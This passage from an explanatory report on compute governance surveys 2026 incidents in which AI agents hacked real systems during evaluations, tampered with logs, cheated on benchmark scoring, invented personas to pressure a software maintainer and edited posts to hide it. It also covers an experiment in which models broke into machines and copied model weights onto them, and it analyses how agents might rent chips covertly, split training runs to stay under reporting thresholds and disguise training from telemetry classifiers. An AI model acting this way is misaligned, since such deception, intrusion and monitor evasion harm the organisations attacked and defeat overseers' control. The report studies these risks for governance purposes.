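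The agents tried to conceal some of their behaviour. According to Greenblatt, they found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the results, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI found that none of the attempts at tampering it observed had altered the logs shown to its graders and monitors. It also found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers.

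OpenAI attributes the incident partly to impossible tasks. ExploitGym contained 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded agents for finding unintended routes to an answer, and such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

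### Tests that reached the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have gained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real systems in six of those runs, affecting three organisations. Anthropic started the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, but the earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything.

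The prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but access was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

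The third incident suggests how an agent might fare as a paying tenant. Claude Mythos 5 wanted to publish a malicious software package in a public registry, for which it needed an account, an email address and, apparently, a phone number. It tried several ways to raise money for the number and failed, which closed that route to an account. The identity checks only delayed it, though, because it then found a free email provider that would accept it, opened the account and published the package. Fifteen real systems ran the code within about an hour, before the registry's security systems removed it.

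Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own, had copied itself elsewhere or had deliberately tried to escape. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to other settings because it depends on how often a model in these tests came across a real system that it could mistake for its target.

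Britain's AISI caught its agents sooner. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. But AISI says that most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

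That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. An agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

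On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the test itself.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) concludes from the prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them. AISI partly supports this. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and an error in some prompts made the task look impossible by permitted means. But agents sometimes behaved the same way even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Whether the models broke rules or used loopholes also matters less for compute governance than for judging their character,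 since no operator can write a rule against every possible misuse of its machines.

### Copying a model onto a hacked machine

None of these disclosures describes an agent installing a model on a machine it had broken into. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether agents could do this. In each run, an agent had to find a security flaw in a web application on another machine, obtain login details, transfer a complete model with its supporting software, and start the model. The researchers counted a run as successful only if the new copy answered requests.

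The open models in the experiment, all from the Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B. Some runs ended with the model refusing the task. The researchers' headline rates exclude these refusals, but the last column below includes them.

| Model | Successes, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|
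| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |

The rates excluding refusals are the relevant ones for an agent already trying to replicate. Claude's rate rose from 6 per cent for Opus 4 to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

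The researchers also had Qwen3.6-27B copy itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and then to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. Each machine had a single AI chip, while the copy of Kimi K3 described in the previous section needs sixteen, so a less capable model makes a much smaller hidden workload.

The experiment tested whether agents could break in and replicate, not whether they would do so unprompted, because the prompt told them to. Every target had one easy flaw and no other defences, and the researchers had equipped it with hardware that could run the model. They did not test whether a defender would have noticed. Chains were also unreliable. In the laboratory version, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs against the first target, 9 per cent against the second and 6 per cent against the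 third. Multiplied together, these rates imply about one complete chain in a thousand attempts, although an agent that fails could often try again.

OpenAI's agents broke into defended production systems without installing models there, while the agents in this experiment installed models on undefended machines. An agent that could do both would be a serious problem for any regime that relies on knowing who controls each chip. These results do not show how close current models are to doing both.

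### Anthropic's risk ratings

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low", though higher than for its earlier models. In assessing self-exfiltration, Anthropic relied moderately on the model's apparent lack of hidden goals and the limited harm expected from an escape. It relied only weakly on its own monitoring and the security around the model's weights.

For a persistent rogue internal deployment, meaning one that lasts longer than a few days, Anthropic gave moderate weight only to the lack of evidence that the model would use it for harm. It considered the model's apparent lack of inclination to start one a weak protection. According to Anthropic, even one successful launch could have serious consequences, but an agent that stayed for months would also have to get past safeguards that the company added later. The low rating thus depended mainly on what Anthropic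 believed about the model's motives, and much less on the company's ability to find a hidden deployment.

In the system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic (2026) corrected one description of the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" on 25 June. In August it raised the rating to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cited the recent incidents in hacking tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The change reflected greater uncertainty, and Anthropic had not found a rogue deployment.

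In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) says the August assessment depends mostly on the claim that current models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic bases this claim on tests in which models do badly at hiding their reasoning and actions, and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. Zvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise when it is being tested. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem in time, since it found its own three break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

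### Two readings of the incidents

Developers rightly stress the test conditions. OpenAI and AISI had removed safeguards that their agents would normally face, some of the tasks were impossible, and Anthropic had told Claude that nothing it could reach was real. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its products could cut the rate at which models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Except for ROME, whose mining did not help with its assigned tasks, the agents were trying to do what they had been asked.

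None of the cases involved a covert training run or a lasting hidden workload. ROME's mining started and stopped with individual training episodes. An agent running a sustained operation would also have to conceal it for weeks, across many separate tasks, and none of these agents did that.

On the other hand, developers use their newest models in research clusters before anyone else has them, often with fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. An agent would have its best opportunity to hide a workload there. Faulty settings and shared passwords are also common in large computer systems, so a governance regime that worked only when operators made no mistakes would be of little use.

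People discovered the incidents through a firewall, network and identity monitoring, a service outage, the victim's own security team and a search through old transcripts. No chip count, compute threshold or chip reading raised the alarm in any of the cases, which is also discouraging for compute governance. Most of the agents made little effort to hide from humans, yet their activity lasted between three days and several months before anyone stopped it or discovered it afterwards. An agent that tried to stay hidden would presumably take longer to find.

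Published incidents are a biased sample because they include only what somebody noticed. The absence of a durable hidden workload from these incidents is reasonable evidence that agents do not often set one up carelessly, but much weaker evidence about careful agents. OpenAI's clean-up illustrates how easily a running model can escape attention. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the model family behind the intrusion had stopped. The company then found another version of the model, which was receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone had tried to hide it.

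## Checking who rents, owns and houses the chips

Before a workload starts, governments and companies can identify the customer who rents the chips, keep a register of who owns them, and verify that the chips are in the country where they are supposed to be. The current American proposals mostly respond to Chinese companies getting chips that export controls bar them from buying, rather than to hidden agents. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen both registration and location checks.

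| Check | What it records | Who holds the record | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Names, payment details, internet addresses, devices and times of access | The cloud company | Companies collect the data for their own purposes. A pending bill would let them report suspected misuse voluntarily |
| Chip registry | The location and end user of each advanced chip exported from the United States | The US Commerce Department | Optional under the Chip Security Act, which is not yet law |
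| Location verification | Whether an exported chip is still where its licence allows | The companies, which would report failed checks to the Commerce Department | Compulsory within a year if the Chip Security Act passes. Nvidia is imposing its own software on some foreign customers |

### Identifying the customer

Seferis and Fist (2026) point out in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies already ask for a customer's name, billing address and card details, and log the internet addresses, devices and times of access. A company can therefore tell which account ran which workload, but it can be much less sure that the customer's details are true. In most cases, nobody outside the company sees those details.

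President Biden's 2023 executive order called for American cloud companies to run an identification programme for foreign customers, similar to the "know your customer" checks that banks make. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, but they had not taken effect when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Heim and colleagues had also wanted cloud companies to keep and check records on American customers who used compute on the scale of frontier AI.

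Congress has since returned to the subject through export controls. Chinese companies that cannot legally buy advanced chips can often rent them. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of chips over a network. The AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of the best Nvidia chips to China, also contains language on remote access, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

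All of these measures depend on who the customer is and where they come from. The measures would not cover an agent working through an American software company's account, even if the cloud company had checked that account perfectly.

Renting chips through an existing customer's account is easiest for the agent, because the customer is real. The customer may have given the agent access for ordinary work, or the agent may have found exposed credentials, as agents did in several of the 2026 incidents. Whoever pays the bill is most likely to notice. Based on Erben and colleagues' estimates of training costs, sixteen H100 chips cost around $12,000 a month before any rental markup. A small firm would probably query that charge, but a company that spends millions a month on cloud services might mistake it for another experiment.

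An agent could also recruit a person to open the account, and the cloud company would see genuine documents and a genuine payment card. Banks have long had the same problem with people who lend their names to money launderers, sometimes without knowing what the money is for. Identification still gives investigators somebody to question, but only after they have a reason to investigate.

Strict identity checks are most useful against an agent that invents a customer. The agent would have to produce convincing documents and perhaps appear on a video call, and each attempt gives the company a chance to catch it. But the agent could go to whichever seller checks least, and in 2024 some sellers rented out servers with eight H100s without any identity check.

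### Agents that open their own accounts

Cloud and payment companies have begun to let agents open accounts and buy services on people's behalf, so these companies can no longer treat automation itself as a warning sign. Until recently, companies used puzzles and codes sent by phone to keep out programs that filled in sign-up forms. A phone number requirement obstructed Claude Mythos 5 when it tried to publish its malicious package, although the model eventually found a way around it.

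A person who sends an agent to buy computing time could set a spending limit, a list of permitted sellers and an expiry date, which the payment company would enforce. An agent allowed to spend $200 on test machines could not rent sixteen chips for a month. This would improve on the common practice of giving an agent a password or card number, which lets it do whatever the account allows.

Researchers have also proposed agent identifiers, credentials that name an agent and link it to the developer or customer responsible for it. A cloud company could require one before renting out machines. If an agent started twenty extra servers to finish a job sooner and left them running, its owner could use the identifier to find every account the agent had used, at every company, and cancel them together. The cloud companies could also see that twenty apparently separate rentals belonged to the same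 agent.

An agent that is trying to hide can easily leave off its identifier. It can pose as a human customer or borrow the identifier of an agent that has permission. Developers also can't force downloaded copies of open models to carry identifiers. Cloud companies could refuse to rent machines to agents without them, but they would then have to distinguish agents from people using the same web page, and agents already use ordinary browsers. Identifiers would therefore help mostly with careless agents. Evidence from 2026 suggests that careless agents are more common than scheming ones, so identifiers may well be worth having even if they do little against the schemers.

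### Registers of chips

Shavit's chip registry would record every sale from the factory onwards, so that an inspector could notice when a chip had gone missing. The United States has nothing so complete. Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every advanced chip that leaves the country, but would not require it to. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, wants the record to be compulsory because a later treaty could use it too.

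Even a compulsory record would cover only exported chips. The largest known data centre is in Indiana, and most of the leading American developers' clusters are in the United States, where the act would not require anyone to register them. An insider agent at an American laboratory would be using chips that the registry did not list.

A domestic registry would close that gap, but it would not expose an agent that hijacks chips, because a hijacking changes none of the registry's entries. A registry matters when an agent has a willing human operator, who could buy a cluster and keep it secret. It would also help with later checks, because inspectors cannot meter a data centre's power supply without knowing that the data centre exists. After an intrusion, officials could use a good registry to find out whom to warn, instead of working it out machine by machine.

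Someone also has to check the register. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has such limited resources that stopping smugglers has been almost impossible.

### Verifying where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. It could accept periodic inspections or company statements. The toughest option is a signal, or ping, from the chip itself.

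Ping-based verification works by timing. The chip exchanges messages with a server over a secure channel, and the server estimates the distance from the time the messages take, as TechSpot explains. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance ≈ 100 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Its owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the answer travel faster than light. Cables follow indirect routes and network equipment adds delays, so the true distance is usually shorter than this limit. Tim Fist, a former engineer who co-wrote the paper with Seferis, told reporters that the method could establish which country a chip is in.

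Some evidence suggests that tracking the location of chips is feasible. Google already tracks its own AI chips in its data centres, two people familiar with its operations told Reuters in 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes work on Nvidia's H100. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking was feasible, though he has nothing from them in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

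Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers use it to monitor how their chips perform in different data centres, and the readings could show which country the chips are in. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt the software. US government auditors could then use it to track the chips. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China.

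On the day of the hearing, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, approved adding the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker who had to agree. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but its deadlines are generous. If the committee's text passed unchanged in December 2026, the basic mechanism would become compulsory by December 2027. The Commerce Department would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and could require them in the two years after that.

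The act deals with tampering mainly through reports. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require companies by rule to report failed location checks, including any evidence of attempts to disable or trick the mechanism. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, objects that a draft of the bill did not settle what happens when users send false signals, or how to verify a chip's location once somebody has compromised the protected part that confirms it.

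An agent seldom needs to tamper with the location check. A tenant, an insider, an administrator and an outsider who breaks into a company's servers over the internet all use chips that are already where they should be, so the ping comes back from the right country. The check could catch a human accomplice who ships chips abroad for an agent, or an agent that buys chips through a front company and sends them to a forbidden destination.

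Rehman's main complaint about the bill, that its inspections are "periodic", also applies to agents. Rehman argues that owners who know the date can move their chips first, which is why nuclear inspectors also make short-notice visits. Moving racks of chips takes days and leaves traces, but an agent that knows the date of a visit can stop its workload in seconds and restart it when the inspector leaves.

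Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect, which could shut off stolen hardware. A hijacked chip in a lawful data centre would still have a valid licence, unless the licence also limited what the chip may run. Officials would then have to find out what it is running.

### METR's analysis of rogue replication

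In 2024 METR, whose researchers later examined what OpenAI's agents had done, published an analysis of rogue replication, in which a population of agents grows outside anyone's control. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents obtaining compute, or to their multiplying until they matched the work of thousands or even millions of people.

The finding was plausible at the time for access to chips, even for agents without superhuman skill. Some sellers asked for almost no identification, many chips were not in any official record, and an agent with money could work through paid intermediaries. A population of many small groups, each with its own machines and accounts, would also survive the discovery of any one group, much as criminal networks do.

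The usual objection is that such agents would hold far fewer chips than lawful developers. At the cost used above, about $8,750 per H100 per year, a population of agents spending $10 million a year could keep about 1,100 chips running. OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for inference in 2025, more than 400 times as many. The agents could run about 70 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, but they could not train anything near the frontier. Growth would also make them easier to find, since every additional machine needs a payment, an account and a physical location. Governments may not be able to prevent the crimes that fund the agents, but they could make it much harder to spend that money on chips.

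METR's finding and the objection are partly compatible. METR considered how large the agent population could become, while the objection concerns its size relative to lawful developers. Agents that did the work of thousands of people might still hold a tiny share of the world's chips. Doing the work of millions would take far more money and hardware, so the objection is stronger against the top of METR's range. A few thousand chips would be negligible in a race with the largest developers, but they would matter more if governments had agreed to slow AI development, because the agents would keep working while lawful developers were held back. A government that could keep the population small might still fail to eliminate it.

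Since 2024, the technical obstacles have shrunk faster than the economic ones. Agents have shown they can install models on poorly defended machines and break into a well-known company's production systems. But no agent in the incidents developers disclosed in 2026 earned enough to pay for its own chips. The legal barriers have changed little for an agent that rents its machines, since the bills closest to passing are about China.

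### Splitting a job to stay under the threshold

A population of agents, or a company with something to hide, might try to get more compute by spreading it over many rentals. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the way money launderers split payments to stay below reporting limits. They describe three forms. A developer can train a model in stages, each at a different cloud company, and move the partly trained weights from one to the next. It can train at several companies at once and combine the results at intervals. Or it can disguise the training as other work, such as serving users or forecasting the weather.

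Seferis and Fist propose to detect all three with measurements that cloud companies can take without reading a customer's code or data. The company first sorts individual workloads by total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between servers. A workload that exceeds fixed limits on all three measures counts as training, one that exceeds only one or two limits counts as potentially training, and one below every limit counts as something else. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 at this stage, so that a run divided into as many as a hundred equal parts would still show up.

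The second step adds up each customer's suspicious workloads. For every possible period, it sums the operations of workloads that ran one after another. It also sums workloads that ran in parallel, but only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If a combined total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, somebody inspects the customer. Seferis and Fist regard a delay of three years or more as effectively safe, because frontier models will have advanced by then.

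Seferis and Fist make a good argument that disguise can make a workload look bigger than it is but never smaller. A customer can add fake activity to a training run but cannot remove the operations or communication it needs. Relying on this leads to false alarms, however. A thousand H100s at peak speed perform 10^24 operations in less than twelve days, whatever they are doing, so any company that serves a popular model will keep producing workloads that are "potentially training". Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they assume that fewer than ten cloud companies, and few customers, operate at this scale. As clusters grow, inspectors will need a dependable way to separate training from inference, or they will spend most of their time inspecting ordinary business. The paper's argument rests on assumptions, and it reports no trial on real cloud records, so the rate of false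 alarms is unknown.

Cloud companies would also have to share records. If a developer divided a run of 10^26 operations equally among ten of them, each would see 10^25, a tenth of the threshold, and have no reason to report it. Only someone with all ten records could calculate the total. Seferis and Fist suggest that the companies exchange customer identifiers in place of names, or send their records to a central regulator. They think this is technically easy, since the companies already have the data. They see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure. In 2026, lawmakers in Washington were still debating whether cloud companies should be allowed to report voluntarily.

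Sharing works only if the ten records carry the same customer's identifier, because the method examines one customer at a time. An agent that rented through ten recruited people would look like ten customers with 10^25 operations each, and nobody would add up the total. A regulator could instead look for large flows of data between any two accounts, whoever held them, but it would need traffic records for everyone who rents at scale.

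Seferis and Fist themselves identify one technical way that detection could fail. If developers learn to train the parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end, the parallel workloads will exchange too little data to be noticed. Experiments have reduced the communication by a factor of about 500, though only for models of up to a billion parameters, on four servers with eight H100s each. Seferis and Fist argue that for frontier models, even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be large and would come at regular intervals that a cloud company could recognise.

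Copies of a finished model don't need such a breakthrough, because they can work without exchanging any weights. One copy on sixteen H100s would perform at most 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, half the limit in the first step. A hundred copies would together perform about 1.6 × 10^18 operations per second, fast enough to trigger an inspection. But they would run in parallel and send each other little more than text, so the method would not add up their operations, even if one customer had rented all 1,600 chips.

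## Telling training from inference by a chip's own readings

A rule that restricts training and permits inference only works if somebody can tell the two apart, preferably without reading anyone's code. Seferis and Fist's method for catching split-up training runs depends on this too. It adds up records from cloud companies, and those records will be wrong if tenants can pass training off as other work.

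AI chips already produce telemetry, meaning routine readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use, which data-centre staff use to spot faults. Workload classification means using such readings to infer whether a machine is training a model, running one or doing something else. Researchers have doubted that it would work against someone trying to defeat it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed making classifiers robust to customers who game them as an unsolved problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that a state could easily fake many of the readings, for example by letting training run 20 per cent slower.

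### Why training looks different

A model turns an input into an output by means of a forward pass. Each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with N active weights therefore needs about 2N operations per token. Inference consists entirely of forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change to reduce the model's error and costs about twice as much as the forward pass:

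inference ≈ 2N operations per token

training ≈ 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this threefold difference as a physical limit on evasion. A developer can spread the extra operations over time, but cannot leave them out and still train the model. However, telemetry does not show how many tokens a chip has processed, and the same number of operations could train a model on one million tokens or run it on three million. To draw a conclusion from total energy use, a verifier would also need a trustworthy count of the tokens.

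The pattern of a chip's readings over time reveals more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide a training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update, when the chip changes the model's weights. During the update, the chip probably spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power draw dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp found the update to be the most recognisable part of training. The cycle repeats thousands of times, and chips that train a model together also pause to exchange results. Inference involves no updates, and its load tends to follow users' requests.

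But other programs can have a similar rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three decision rules on five loads that were not training, and every rule misclassified all five as training in at least 97 per cent of traces. A snapshot is even less reliable. Rahman and Tajdari compared the amount of arithmetic with the amount of memory traffic in 286 set-ups without training, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

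### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings from Nvidia's management software once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. Collecting these readings does not slow the chip down or reveal a customer's code, data or weights. Rahman and Tajdari contrast this with WAVE, which identifies types of inference from much more detailed measurements but adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time.

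The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a current data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which the researchers had disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the data, and the trees' combined votes determine the result. Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 numbers from each, such as the average power draw, how much it varied and how regularly it repeated.

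The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly as training or not training. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. The classifier was tested on runs it had not seen, but it had usually seen other runs of the same workload, including the disguised ones.

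Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether the classifier would work on chips it had not been trained on. When they trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it labelled at least 99 per cent of undisguised work correctly. A classifier trained on a single consumer chip often labelled less than half the work correctly on data-centre chips, so a regulator would need recordings from a range of hardware.

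### Five rounds of disguise and detection

The researchers then ran five rounds in which they designed new ways to disguise training, aimed at weaknesses in the current classifier, and retrained the classifier on recordings of the disguised training. This produced 20 families of disguise. In the last round, they designed disguises with white-box access, meaning they could inspect the classifier itself.

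A classifier can be expected to detect disguises it was trained on, so Rahman and Tajdari also tested how well it would detect ones nobody had anticipated. For each family of disguises, they trained the classifier on ordinary work and the other families, then measured how often it caught the one left out.

| Round | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining on the same disguise | Detected after retraining with the disguise left out |
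|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, white-box | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The average detection rate for a disguise the classifier hadn't seen before was 95.2 per cent across the 18 families designed without white-box access, and 92.2 per cent with the two white-box families included. These averages give every family equal weight, but an evader would not choose a disguise at random. When the classifier hadn't seen one of the simplest families, from the first round, it detected that family in only about 59 per cent of windows. The lowest detection rate, 43 per cent, was for a small fine-tuning job, which is also the kind of training that an agent with few chips could run.

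Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has a structural advantage. Their evidence is strongest for training on several chips at once, where the classifier caught each unseen disguise at least 99.6 per cent of the time. The chips must exchange data during training, which is hard to conceal. But the largest machine in the experiment had eight chips, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be at least as distinctive because they need even more communication, which is plausible but untested.

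The evaders also worked in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models, and did not write low-level code for the chips. An agent skilled at writing such code might evade detection better. The honest workloads did not include a service answering many users at once, which is a large part of what AI chips do commercially, so the false-alarm rate in a working data centre could be quite different from 3 per cent.

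Disguising a training run slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables instead of using telemetry, found that four disguises cut training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent. A fine-tuning job that normally takes a thousand chips 29 days would then take between 40 and 94 days. A company racing its competitors would find that delay painful. An agent with no deadline might accept it, although the delay gives everyone else more time to notice the missing chips.

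### Ten hidden jobs among ten thousand

A classifier that is right 98 per cent of the time can still produce mostly false alarms when hidden training is rare. Suppose that a cloud company runs 10,000 honest jobs that involve no training, and 10 more that secretly do. The verifier judges each job once, from a single window, using the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured:

true alarms = 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10

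false alarms = 10,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 306

The verifier catches almost every hidden job, but only about one alarm in 32 is real. In the experiment, by contrast, 97 per cent of alarms were correct, because well over half of the runs were training. If a company had only one hidden job, about one alarm in 300 would be real, and most companies would presumably have none.

The classifier gives each window a probability of training, so the verifier could reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, without retraining the classifier. It would then miss more of the hidden training. To get as many true alarms as false ones in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.06 to 0.1 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to lower the threshold instead and accept more false alarms.

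Watching each job for longer may be better. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. If false alarms occur at random, an honest job will have about 88 flagged windows in a day, while undisguised training that runs all day will have about 2,850. Training under the disguise that the classifier caught only 43 per cent of the time would still have more than 1,200. A verifier who investigated only jobs with more than 200 flagged windows would then find practically all the hidden training and investigate almost no honest jobs.

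But false alarms are unlikely to be random, because a program with a rhythm like that of training will keep that rhythm all day. In the worst case, the same 306 honest jobs set off the alarm in nearly every window, and longer observation doesn't help. The actual pattern is probably somewhere between random alarms and this worst case, and a verifier could find out where by running the classifier for a few weeks on machines whose work it already knows.

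*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a rule of this kind with a probe outside the chip. The monitor raised an alarm only after flagging three out of five successive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 10,000 chips produced one every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive more than a thousand an hour.

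Whether 316 alarms are too many depends on how hard each one is to check. An honest operator can look up who started the job and read its code, perhaps in a few minutes, so a large data centre could get through the list in a week or so. An outside inspector who isn't allowed to see code or data would need the customer's cooperation each time. Inspectors could shorten the list by ignoring small jobs, but an agent's hidden fine-tuning may well be one of them. Staff may also stop taking the alarms seriously if 31 are false for every true one. OpenAI's responders explained away a genuine alert in June 2026 even without that many false alarms.

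### When the evader can read the detector

Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round "a disaster scenario for governance". They compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator, stealing the classifier and arranging its own workloads accordingly.

If rival states agreed to monitor each other's data centres, each would insist on inspecting the detector and would probably keep a copy, so neither would need to steal it. Each government would want to be sure that the foreign software on its machines does not collect secrets and cannot be rigged to produce false accusations. White-box access, as in the fifth round, would then be the normal case, because the agreement would depend on it.

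Even detection rates of 43 to 87 per cent may be too optimistic for such an agreement. Rahman and Tajdari measured them after retraining the classifier, against evaders who had studied the previous version. The version the evaders had studied caught them as little as 6 per cent of the time. If the verifier had to disclose every new version before using it, an evader could always study the current one, and 6 per cent would be the more relevant figure.

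A regulator working within one country could keep its detector secret, at least until a company challenged an accusation in court, but an AI agent might still obtain a copy. An insider agent often has access to much of its developer's code, which may include the monitoring software. A random forest needs little computing power, so an agent with a copy could test a disguise thousands of times on an ordinary processor before using it on the monitored chips. An operator should assume that an agent as persistent as those that tried to fool OpenAI's scoring program would also study a workload detector. The operator should therefore keep the detector's code and settings where its agents cannot read them.

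The parties could agree on an open method but keep some of its details unpredictable. They might train many detectors from the same public recipe and pick one at random after the monitored period ends. Anyone hiding training would then need a disguise that works against all of them. Nobody has measured how much this would help, and a disguise that removes the signs of training might work against every detector that relies on those signs.

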